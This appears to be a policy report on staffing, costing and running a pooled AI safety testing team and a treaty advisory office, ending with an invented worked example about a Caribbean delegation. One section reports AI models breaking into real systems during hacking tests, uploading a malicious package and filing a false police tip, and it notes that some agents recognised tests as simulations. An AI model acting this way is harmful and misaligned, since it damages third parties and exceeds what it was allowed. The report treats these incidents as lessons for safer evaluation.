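3. At three minutes each, human graders need about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work for one person.

The margin of 5 points applies to one rate, and the margin on the gap between two languages' rates can reach about 7 points. Halving the margin on each rate would take four times as many prompts. The margins are also valid only if the prompts are a fair sample of what fraudsters would ask, which no calculation can guarantee.

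Writing good prompts takes longer than grading the answers. Translating an English set is cheaper, but *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, acknowledges that translation may subtly change a prompt's meaning. Native speakers would need about 480 hours to write all 1,925 prompts at 15 minutes each. Having a second person grade one answer in five adds about 58 hours. Including the first round of grading, the total is about 830 hours, or $16,600 at an assumed $20 an hour. Generating the models' answers adds almost nothing to the cost.

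An AI grader would save most of the 290 hours, but in the joint tests AI graders were usually more lenient than people. A grader that wrongly accepts one answer in ten shifts the result by 10 points, twice the team's margin of error. A sensible compromise is to have the AI grader sort the answers and people grade the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest.

Tests of long autonomous tasks cost far more. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and the joint hacking tests allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Ten attempts at each of 119 tasks would use at most about 3 billion tokens per model, which would cost $15,000 at an assumed $5 per million. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the token budget grew at the same rate from July 2025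 to December 2026, the same test would now cost between about $80,000 and $280,000 per model. These figures are rough because prices vary and many attempts end early, and they exclude staff time. If a specialist needs two weeks to build each of 50 new tasks, the work would take about two years.

A small pooled team should therefore put its own money into language tests and rely on larger institutes for most tests of dangerous capabilities. The panel's November brief on building AI capacity supports this choice. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that data is the most reusable part of an AI system but currently attracts the least investment. Good test prompts are reusable data, because the team can put the same 385 questions to every new model.

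### When the team cannot get the model

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that many people question the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Evaluators who work at a company's invitation have a reason not to annoy it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that such access produces useful results. Even the American government's framework for testing advanced models' hacking ability is voluntary, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

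Client governments could use their purchasing to press for access. A supplier would find it harder to ignore sixty health ministries than one if they all refused to sign a contract until it admitted the pooled team. This would not work for models that a company keeps for its own use or sells only to selected customers.

Export rules could also block the team, even when a company is willing to give it access. The United States restricted access to advanced models earlier in 2026 and then lifted the restrictions, and the UN panel expects national security to keep limiting access to the most powerful ones. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts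 technology already public through open-source releases. Under those rules the team could still run language tests on Chinese chatbots from Nairobi, but would probably need a licence to hold a restricted model's weights.

The pooled team could avoid both obstacles by writing the prompts and having a partner institute that already has access to the model run them and return the answers. The partner works for its own government, which may not want results that embarrass one of the country's leading AI companies. The team could check for tampering by including prompts to which it already knows the model's answers, or by sending the same set to two institutes. It could not stop a partner from taking months to reply.

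A team can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone may download the weights. Both models in the chat test were open-weight. The team can keep its prompts secret, and it can repeat a test at any time because the developer cannot withdraw the model. It can also measure how easily someone could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which the UN panel considers a serious weakness of open models. But testing an open model teaches the team little about another company's closed model.

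Running a large open-weight model also requires expensive computers. According to Xinhua, participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. A pool in Nairobi or Bridgetown could run open models and AI graders for a whole region. It would not help test closed models, which run on their developers' machines.

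Renting computers is quicker than building a pool and probably cheaper for a team that runs a few tests a month. But The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that the United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers. If a team rents from an American or Chinese company, a dispute that cuts off its access to a model could also cut off its computers. A regional pool would reduce that risk, though most of its chips would still come from abroad.

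### When a test reaches real systems

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (2026) and The Indian Express (2026).

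Some agents in the joint test recognised that they were in a simulation, while the models in Anthropic's tests failed to recognise that they were in the real world, so it is risky to rely on what a model believes about its surroundings. The joint tests avoided real damage by using tools that only imitated their effects, but this made the tests less realistic and easier for an agent to recognise as simulations.

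In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). One model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. The police objected that two months had passed before anyone detected and reported it.

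A pooled team would need stricter habits than a company, because an accident would embarrass every government that pays for it. A state that wants developers to compensate its hacked banks could find itself co-owner of the team that hacked one. At a minimum:

1. The team runs hacking tests on machines with no route to the internet, and an engineer who did not set them up checks this before each run.
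2. A person watches the run and can stop it.
3. If anything reaches a real system, the team tells the owner and all member states within 24 hours.
4. The founding agreement sets out who pays for the damage, and the team carries insurance.

These precautions make testing for dangerous abilities more expensive. A language test run through a public chatbot carries hardly any such risk, because the model only writes text.

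### When results go out of date

The network published its first results from the chat test in February 2025, and the full paper by Vij and colleagues appeared in January 2026. By then the companies were selling newer models, so the scores were of little use to a negotiator, although the lessons about grading still hold.

Tests also become less useful over time. The UN panel reports that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. A model may also have memorised the answers if the test was public when the model was trained. The network put its chat prompts on a public website, which helps other researchers but makes the prompts less reliable for testing later models.

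A pooled team should therefore keep most of its prompts private and publish a sample, perhaps 50 per language, so that outsiders can judge their quality. Member states could inspect the rest under supervision. The test ban treaty's data centre is more open and gives its members the raw recordings, but releasing those doesn't affect later earthquakes, whereas developers could train their models on released prompts.

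Repeating a language test takes little work once the prompts exist. For each new model, the team would collect 1,925 answers in the five languages and spend about 96 hours grading them. With three graders, it could finish within two weeks of the model's release and publish a two-page result long before any paper. Each result should state the model's version and an expiry date, such as six months after the test or the day the developer replaces that version, whichever comes first.

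Test results go out of date, which also affects how a state should draft an agreement. A clause that requires a fixed score on a named test may become meaningless within a year, once every model passes the test or has memorised it. A better clause would name the body that chooses the tests and specify how often it must update them and who may see the results.

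## Who could credibly staff it

If an AI safety agreement names a body to choose the tests, governments that dislike a result will start by asking who works there. Different people will ask the same about the advisory office's lawyers and scientists. Planners should therefore decide whom the person in each job has to convince before they look for candidates.

Client governments want advisers who keep their secrets and take their concerns seriously. Danish has asked the UN's scientific panel to work out how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data, and whether the gains from AI come from replacing workers. A minister who cares about those questions will soon stop consulting an adviser who only wants to discuss biological weapons.

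The United States and China need to believe the testers, even if they dislike the advisers, whose job is to help other states bargain with them. A test result that either can dismiss as the other's work is of little use in a negotiation. Some objections can't be answered by any choice of scientists. When the General Assembly voted on the members of the scientific panel, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", which a testing team could partly satisfy by employing and training people from client states.

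AI companies decide whether testers see a model before its release, and they worry about leaks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, advertised for a security engineer in August, saying its work requires "a high degree of trust" from developers, governments and the public (METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*). Other scientists mostly want sound methods, and the team can publish its methods for them to check.

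The advisers can therefore manage with their clients' trust, while the testers have to convince all of these groups.

### Where the staff could come from

Planners could recruit from seven groups. In this table, availability means the chance of hiring someone full time on an ordinary public-sector salary.

| Source | Skill | Independence | Availability | Likeliest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
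| AI safety institutes | Excellent at testing; some have worked on unreleased models | Weak towards their own government | Low | They still answer to London or Washington |
| Non-profit evaluators | Excellent at testing, little treaty experience | Good towards governments, weaker towards a main funder | Low | They depend on companies for access |
| Universities | Strong on methods and languages, often slow | Good if their grants are public | High part time, low full time | Companies pay for their research |
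| Former company staff | Know how developers train models and where tests fall short | Weak while they hold shares | Very low | Their savings and friends are at the company |
| Former diplomats and trade lawyers | Strong on drafting and tactics, weak on AI | Good towards AI companies | High | They cannot tell a good test from a bad one |
| Experts from developing countries working abroad | Testing or legal skill, plus a client's language | Depends on the employer | Fair, if they can work remotely | They left, and no longer know the country |
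| Secondees from client states | Know their own ministry, still learning the rest | None towards their own state | Fair, but the ministry loses them | They will read other clients' files |

Former company staff are the hardest case, because the job that gave them their knowledge is also the reason to distrust them. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls assuming that most worthwhile safety research had to happen inside a company, and now calls that "a bad take". Irving thinks company safety teams work within a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. A recruit from a company may well be limited in the same way.

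A recruit from an AI company may still be a tough tester. The British institute employs people from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). However, the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't check whether anyone went easier on a former employer. A pooled team that publishes its results can offer better proof that its testers are impartial.

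Staff at an AI safety institute answer to a government. In September the British government made Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute, the institute's vice-chair and the security adviser to a government AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). That is a sensible use of an expert, but it would alarm a delegation about to argue with Britain. The American centre is a clearer warning. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

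The advisory office should therefore hire people who have left an institute, and never borrow people who will go back. The testing team can borrow such people more safely, because other scientists can repeat a published test. But former institute staff may have to keep the most useful things they learned there confidential.

Experts from developing countries who work abroad are probably the best recruits and the easiest to overlook. A Nigerian researcher at a British university might be able to write fraud prompts in Hausa and explain the results to a minister in Abuja. The minister may distrust someone who emigrated, especially a critic of the government, so every client should have the right to refuse an adviser without giving a reason. Many of these experts will not give up a permanent post for a new organisation with five years of funding, so half-time contracts that let them stay where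 they are would attract more of them.

Secondees are cheap, and the ACWL's secondments show that governments value them. But sixty governments negotiating the same text may all be clients, so a secondee from Rwanda, for example, should work only on public explanations and Rwanda's own requests. On the testing team, a Kenyan secondee could grade answers in Swahili unless Kenya had requested the test, in which case a Tanzanian secondee could grade them.

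### How comparable bodies choose people

The UN ran an open call for its scientific panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the UN, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. This suggests that plenty of experts will serve part time in a prestigious role, but it is weak evidence of how many would take a full-time job.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms for members, who serve in a personal capacity and don't speak for a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The Secretary-General had to choose members based on expertise, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, while giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The final list had 19 women and 21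 men.

The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to one expert nominated by Russia, who Ukraine said managed a leading state-owned bank. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must continue to disclose them. But the resolution does not specify which interests are disqualifying, so Ukraine could allege a conflict of interest but could not cite a rule that the appointment broke.

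An advisory office could copy the panel's open call and published criteria. It should not copy the vote, which would let any government publicly attack individual employees. The board can choose the director, and the director can hire everyone else. Britain's representative asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, which is also worth copying.

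The International AI Safety Report, a yearly research review by Bengio and colleagues, separates the people governments nominate from the people who write it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated its expert advisory panel. The report does not name the United States among them. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the text. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed drafts, as did civil society groups such as the African Centre for Technology Studies.

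This arrangement protects the text from governments, but it leaves the drafting to a fairly small group. None of the writers lists an institution in Africa or Latin America. Nine of the secretariat's 14 staff work at the British institute, and the other five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. A reviewer from Rwanda can correct a paragraph on language but will find it harder to add a new chapter. The advisory office could let clients nominate reviewers for its public papers, as long as people from client states also help write the papers.

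National institutes hire more like ordinary employers. Candidates for a research post at the British institute go through a technical assessment and several interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from June. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* says the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor visas. Non-technical staff must meet civil service rules, which generally require Commonwealth citizenship or a settled right to live in Britain. A Kenyan policy analyst would therefore qualify on nationality, but a Senegalese one usually would not. Neither document has a rule on owning shares in AI companies or on moving between the institute and a company.

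### What testers earn

The highest published salary is more than nine times the lowest. The dollar figures for British employers use the exchange rate in The New York Times' article, about $1.34 to the pound.

| Employer and job | Published yearly pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, research engineer | £45,505 to £51,241 | $61,000 to $69,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, principal data scientist | £82,500 | $111,000 |
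| AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 | $87,000 to $195,000 |
| METR, research staff | $250,000 to $450,000 | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| METR, security engineer | $328,000 to $579,000 | $328,000 to $579,000 |

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised its two posts this autumn, and its pay is close to a university's. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, and METR was willing to pay exceptional researchers well above its range. Total pay at the companies can be far higher because it often includes shares. The New York Times reported that many of the British institute's recruits gave up packages worth millions of dollars.

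The UN pays its professional staff by grade, with a supplement for the cost of living in each city. An AI tester therefore earns about the same as an economist of the same grade and seniority. This would make it hard to run the testing team as an ordinary UN office.

Britain got round a similar problem by leaving its civil service salaries unchanged and adding a "technical allowance". At the highest level in the institute's June advertisement, the allowance of £73,475 more than doubles the base salary of £71,525. The 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. A treaty body that inherits a rigid pay scale could do the same.

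The allowance has helped the institute build a staff of about 100, though it expected to fill the June post at £85,000 to £95,000, around half of METR's minimum. People evidently accept lower pay in return for access to unreleased models from several developers, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and the attention of the prime minister's office. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay long.

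Irving has since left, for family reasons rather than pay, to start a non-profit research group in California. Yarin Gal, another research director, has also left. In May 2026 researchers from the institute's alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, helped found a non-profit called Resolution, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*. The funder Coefficient Giving has given Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends partly on how successfully it hires. A pooled team would recruit from the same small group of people.

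People also leave for reasons other than money. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and its director lost the job within days of starting in April. Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that the successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A candidate who knows this will probably ask about the director's contract before the salary.

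### A plan for twenty people

The advisory office and the testing team need separate employers, so this plan puts 15 people in the office and five on the team. The salaries are assumptions based on the pay above and on what experienced lawyers and diplomats might accept in Geneva.

| Role | People | Salary each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advisory office** | | | |
| Director | 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
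| Treaty lawyers | 4 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| AI scientists | 3 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Country advisers | 4 | $130,000 | $520,000 |
| Conflicts officer | 1 | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Editor and translator | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Finance and office manager | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Testing team** | | | |
| Head of testing | 1 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Research engineers | 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
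| Security engineer | 1 | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| Language test manager | 1 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| **Both** | **20** | | **$3,500,000** |

If pensions and insurance add 25%, the payroll comes to $4.375 million a year.

1. The advisory office accounts for $2.25 million in salaries, or about $2.81 million with pensions and insurance. Its budget of $3.75 million then leaves nearly $940,000 for rent, travel and the outside lawyers who step in when clients disagree.
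2. The testing team accounts for $1.25 million, or about $1.56 million with the extras. This is on top of the advisory office's budget, so the team needs donors of its own.

The country advisers would be former diplomats who call ministries before each session and know which official will answer. Each would cover about ten LDCs, and more once small island states joined. They should come from the regions they serve, and at least one needs to work in French and one in Portuguese. With four lawyers, two can attend a negotiating session while the other two work on new drafts overnight.

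The AI scientists explain evidence and never run tests for the office, but they should have run many elsewhere. Without that experience, they won't notice when the testing team has made a mistake.

The testing team needs two research engineers so that one can check the machines the other sets up before a hacking test. The security engineer protects the secret prompts and any model weights the team holds. The security engineer's salary is the highest in the plan, but it only just reaches the bottom of METR's range for a similar job. The language test manager hires native speakers by the hour and trains them to grade consistently.

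Paying the four technical testers on British terms, at £110,000 (about $148,000) each, would save roughly $670,000 a year, including the extras. But a new pooled team cannot offer access to unreleased models, as the British institute can, so it would be asking people to accept lower pay for less interesting work. It is better to pay METR's minimum at first and reconsider once the team has good access to models.

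METR's salaries somewhat overstate the problem. It hires for an office in Berkeley, near several leading AI companies, where living costs are high. An engineer who wants to stay in Nairobi or Geneva has fewer rival offers and might well accept less pay than the plan allows.

The office should also hire its 15 people in stages, starting with a director, two lawyers, one scientist, one country adviser and the conflicts officer. These six could serve the first dozen clients. The conflicts officer has to be among them because the rules on shares and past employers affect everyone else's hiring.

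### Rules for staff and what they cost in talent

Every rule that makes the staff more credible also removes some of the best candidates. The cost varies a lot between rules.

Nobody on either staff should own shares or options in a company that develops frontier models, except through a broad investment fund. New staff would have six months to sell. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, The New York Times reported in May. At that valuation, a $50,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth about $11 million, ignoring dilution from later share issues. Some of the most experienced company staff will refuse to sell, and the testing team should accept that it can't hire them.

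Some people will want to sell their shares but can't, because the company is private and restricts sales. They could hand the shares to an independent trustee with orders to sell as soon as possible, and stay off all work that affects the company until the shares are sold. A trustee alone isn't enough, because the owner still knows which company they have a stake in.

**Cooling-off periods on arrival.** An advisory body that refused to hire anyone within a year of their leaving an AI company would lose useful expertise, because a tester's knowledge of how a company trains its models goes out of date quickly. Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the British institute in April 2024, so a one-year ban would have delayed him by another eight months. The body would lose less by letting new staff start at once but keeping them away from their former employer's models, and from clauses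 aimed mainly at that company, for a year.

In a small team, this works only if the recruits come from different employers. If two of the four technical testers came from OpenAI, only the other two could test its models. The team should hire no more than one tester from any company in the same year.

**Cooling-off periods on departure.** Matt Clifford, who drew up Britain's AI strategy, resigned in September as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, to take a job at Anthropic. An MP had raised a possible conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work, but the chair of a parliamentary committee said questions remained.

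The risk is greater at the advisory body because its staff know which clauses clients would trade away. They should wait six months before joining an AI company or a delegation that negotiates opposite a former client. This will put off younger researchers, who may see the job as a step towards a company. Half pay during the wait would make it less of a deterrent, and would cost $62,500 for an engineer on $250,000. Staff should also have to report a job offer when they start discussing it, and stop work on that company's models the same day.

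All staff should publish their employers, grants and consulting work over the past five years, and say whether a partner or close relative works for an AI company. Members of the UN panel must disclose such interests, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish them. Publication would deter a few people who value their privacy and some consultants whose contracts forbid them to name clients. It would still deter fewer qualified people than the other rules, and it would let delegations judge possible bias for themselves.

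University staff may also have conflicts of interest, because AI companies often support academic research with money or free computing. Anyone the office employs half time should give up such support for AI safety projects. Some will decline, but the office can still ask them to review its public papers, with their funding printed at the top.

**Nationality.** The UN panel's limit of two people per nationality would suit the advisory office. With 15 staff, it would guarantee at least eight nationalities. At least eight of the staff should also come from client states. Many good treaty lawyers do, so this shouldn't exclude many of the best candidates.

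The same limit is harder on the testing team, because experience with frontier models is concentrated in a few countries. The team might have to turn down an excellent third American. That would be a real loss in a team of five, but four Americans and a Briton could not easily persuade Beijing. Hiring one American and one Chinese engineer would make it harder for either government to claim that the other had run the tests. Both would need contracts that protected their jobs if their governments complained.

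**Security clearance.** Companies and partner institutes may ask for cleared staff. Requiring a national clearance would suit an international team poorly, because the government that grants clearances could block a hire by refusing one. Britain's ordinary clearances also usually require at least two years of recent residence there, and the highest usually requires ten or more, so a tester who had spent a whole career in Dhaka or Nairobi would usually be ineligible.

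The team should run its own checks on identity, criminal record, past jobs and debts, and limit who can open sensitive files. These checks will satisfy most companies for a language test. They won't give the team access to classified work on biological weapons, and some specialists in that field won't join because they couldn't use what they know. The team can do without both, since partner institutes would run most tests of dangerous abilities.

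## Advising one delegation through a negotiation, step by step

Suppose the advisory office has hired its first six people and gets a request from Saint Alder, an invented Caribbean island state. It has 110,000 people, four banks and a creole that most residents speak at home. Its negotiators at the UN in New York are an ambassador, who also covers climate and fisheries, and a finance ministry official, who flies in for the last week. In this example, which is also invented, governments take up Guterres's proposal and start drafting a framework in 2027.

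Draft Article 7 adapts the demand for mandatory testing in the call that the President of the Republic of Finland published:

> Companies shall test frontier models before deployment. Qualified evaluators shall have sufficient access to assess the risks.

### Taking in the question

The ambassador's email is short: "Can we support Article 7? It sounds sensible." The final session opens in ten weeks.

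A country adviser phones the same day and asks who will decide, and what the government is worried about. It turns out that the finance minister has two concerns the email left out. The minister is afraid that AI companies will stop selling to such a small market if the rules become a nuisance. The minister also wants the emergency right that Mia Mottley demanded in Bridgetown, to cut off a supplier's model. The adviser writes the question back for the ministry to confirm:

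> Saint Alder's banks use foreign models that the state cannot test. Should it support Article 7 as drafted, ask for changes, or stay silent? Can it also get a right to cut off a model? The finance minister will decide four weeks before the session.

Answering the email with "Yes, support it" would have been quick but almost useless. A more serious problem is a client that has no position and whose ambassador is making policy alone. The adviser should suspect this if every reply comes from the ambassador and no minister or senior official is ever copied in.

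### Unpacking the terms

The treaty lawyer first objects to the word "Companies". States adopt the text, so it can place duties only on states. The article should therefore begin "Each state shall require". That correction also gives the duty to Saint Alder, which has nobody to carry it out. The UN's envoy has said that the framework will not be a treaty, so "shall" may become "should".

The scientist and the lawyer then go through the other terms together.

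| Words in the draft | How a company could read them | Wording that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | The newest flagship only | Any model above an agreed capability threshold, including smaller versions and updates |
| Before deployment | Before public sale, but after months of use inside the company | Before anyone outside the developer's test team uses it |
| Qualified evaluators | A consultancy that the company picks and pays | Evaluators from a list that states approve |
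| Sufficient access | The public chatbot, for a week | A version without safeguards, for at least 30 days, and the results of the company's own tests |

Several of the break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, before deploying them to customers. Government.nl's copy of the Paris Call already extends the developers' shutdown promise to "training and internal use", so a delegation can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted the principle elsewhere.

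The draft also doesn't require a company to do anything after a bad result. Under Article 7, a company could find that its model can hack into banks, record this, release the model the next day and still comply.

An adviser who enjoys this work can easily send the client nine pages of analysis. If the ambassador writes back "So what do I say?", the office has explained too much and should limit the analysis to the two or three words worth fighting over.

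### What the island gains and risks

Saint Alder would gain test results on models that its banks already use, which it could not get by itself. The value of those results depends on how much danger the banks are in. The nearest evidence comes from Barbados, where financial regulators found no measurable evidence that AI currently poses a systemic risk to the financial system, though they want closer monitoring (Joseph 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*). An honest adviser includes this finding even though it weakens the case for a strict clause. The treaty article would protect Saint Alder against something that has not happened yet, so the minister should not give up much on fisheries or climate finance to get it.

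The minister's fear about small markets is reasonable. If 5,000 people on the island pay $20 a month for an AI service, the company earns $1.2 million a year there. A separate national approval that costs the company $500,000 would take a large share of that, and it might well leave. If Saint Alder accepts an evaluation that Canada or Singapore has already accepted, the extra cost is close to nothing. The lawyer therefore adds a sentence:

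> A state may rely on an evaluation that another state has accepted.

This also helps the delegation answer an argument it is likely to hear, that strict testing keeps AI from poor countries. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread more quickly in the Global South, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Others will use his second point to support that argument. The delegation can reply that one test every state can rely on delays a model only once, rather than once in each country.

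An adviser who lists only the risks they have a ready answer for has become an advocate for the clause. Here, the adviser has to admit in the memo that a strict rule might make some open models unavailable, and that Saint Alder's schools might miss them.

### Asking for one test

The finance official would like tests of everything, but the office asks the pooled team for only one, whose result could change the minister's mind. It decides against a hacking test because larger institutes already run those, and Saint Alder would support pre-release testing whatever the result. A language test could change what Saint Alder asks for because, as Guterres told the summit, models can be less safe in many languages, including Caribbean creoles.

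Before the test, the minister agrees to make languages a priority if refusal rates for requests for help with bank fraud differ by 15 points or more between English and the island's creole. If the gap is smaller, the delegation will drop the subject. The test costs about $3,000 in wages and takes the team five weeks.

In this invented case, the model refuses 331 of 385 requests in English and 246 of 385 in creole. The gap is 22 percentage points, with a margin of about 6 either way. The scientist notes that the result covers only one model on one date.

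Waste at this step usually comes from tests that somebody wanted for a press release. The office should not order a test unless someone can write down in advance which result would change the advice.

### The two-page memo

The first page of the memo gives the question, a recommendation and three pieces of wording. The second gives the reasons, the objections the delegation will hear and what the office does not know. The minister gets the memo four weeks and two days before the session so that officials have time to disagree with it.

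The preferred text is what Saint Alder would write if it could:

> (1) Each state shall require developers to have frontier models evaluated before anyone outside the developer's test team uses them. (2) Evaluators shall come from a list that states approve. (3) The developer shall give evaluators its own test results and at least 30 days' access to a version without safeguards. (4) Evaluations shall cover languages with little training data. (5) The developer shall not release a model that crosses an agreed capability threshold until evaluators confirm that its safeguards hold. (6) A state may rely on an evaluation that another state has accepted.

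Under the fallback, a company can refuse access but has to publicly explain why, which keeps some pressure on it. The review date is modelled on the one small island states obtained for the 1.5°C limit at Cancún.

> States should ensure that independent evaluators test frontier models before release. A developer that refuses an evaluator access should publish its reasons. States will review this article within eighteen months.

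The refusal point is the hardest to write, because delegations tend to write down what they hope for instead. It should describe an agreement that would leave the island worse off than having none. Saint Alder can now set any conditions it likes on the models its government and banks buy. Companies would prefer one set of rules everywhere, so someone may propose that a model which passes the agreed tests can be sold anywhere without further conditions, which would take that power away.

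> Saint Alder will not join a text that requires it to admit a model to its market or stops it from setting stricter conditions.

The minister also has to decide what "will not join" means. If a two-person delegation blocks consensus alone at midnight, larger governments will start phoning the capital. Saint Alder can probably sustain no more than standing aside and reading out a short statement, and it is better to settle that a month earlier.

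All of this is still a recommendation. If a minister approves every memo within the hour and never changes a word, that is a sign that the adviser is deciding for the client. The office can guard against this by offering two real options, listing the drawbacks of each, and leaving a blank line for the decision. In this case the minister strikes out paragraph 5 of the preferred text, because Saint Alder's tourism firms want new models quickly and the minister would rather not use up goodwill on delaying releases. The scientist thinks this is a mistake, tells the minister so once, and redrafts the text.

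### Turning Mottley's demand into a clause

Asked in Bridgetown about such a "kill switch", Mottley said, "It has to be a condition of the sale," allAfrica reported.

A customer can already stop using a chatbot, so the lawyer must work out what the demand adds. It adds most when a model runs inside another company's product, such as a bank's fraud filter, and the buyer may not know which company to call. The demand also matters when the government wants a model to stop serving everyone on the island.

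In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament proposed a legal power to switch off a model in an emergency. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the government turned down this "last-resort power". The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a switch would do little to protect people.

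They are right that a cut-off in Saint Alder would not stop a hostile AI agent that attacks a bank from abroad. But the objection is much weaker against a model that the island has bought and that begins to misbehave, for example by approving transfers that it should stop. The delegation should ask for the clause on that narrower ground. Lawmakers in Washington also want the government to be able to order dangerous AI tools off quickly, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

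Switching off a model that runs the payment system also stops payments. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers the argument that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. Saint Alder cannot build its own models, so the clause has to cover what happens after a shutdown. It also has to protect people from the government, which might falsely declare an emergency in the week before an election.

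> In an emergency, a state may order a supplier to suspend a model's service to users in its territory. "Supplier" includes a company that offers the model inside another product. An emergency exists when the responsible minister and the central bank or the health authority state in writing that continued use threatens life, essential services or payments. The supplier shall comply within two hours. The order lapses after 72 hours unless a court renews it, and the government shall publish its reasons within a week. During the suspension the supplier shall keep customers' data available, charge nothing, and offer an earlier version or help customers move to another model. The supplier shall not end other services or raise prices because of the order.

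The clause covers services that run on a supplier's machines. If a bank has downloaded an open model, the regulator can only order the bank to stop using it. Liability for a hacked bank belongs in a separate clause, because a company may accept a switch but fight over damages for years. The Paris Call's passage on liability at least mentions cases "where harm crosses borders".

The best argument for the clause is that the developers who signed that text have already promised to build shutdown mechanisms, and Saint Alder is only asking who may use them. As a fallback, the government can write paragraphs 3, 5 and 6 into the contract for its next purchase, whatever the UN decides, and the island's central bank can tell the four banks to do the same. The page would have more influence if every government in the Caribbean used it.

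A switch fails in practice when nobody knows who is supposed to press it. The adviser can check this by asking the finance official which number the ministry would call at two in the morning, and the clause isn't ready if the official takes more than a minute to answer.

### Finding allies

The adviser starts with public statements. The signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call will probably support testing. The UN publishes transcripts of the Geneva Dialogue, including one of *Thematic discussion 3*, an almost three-hour session on safe and secure AI. Speech recognition software produces the transcripts, and they are not official records, so the adviser checks any passage against the video before the ambassador quotes it to the speaker.

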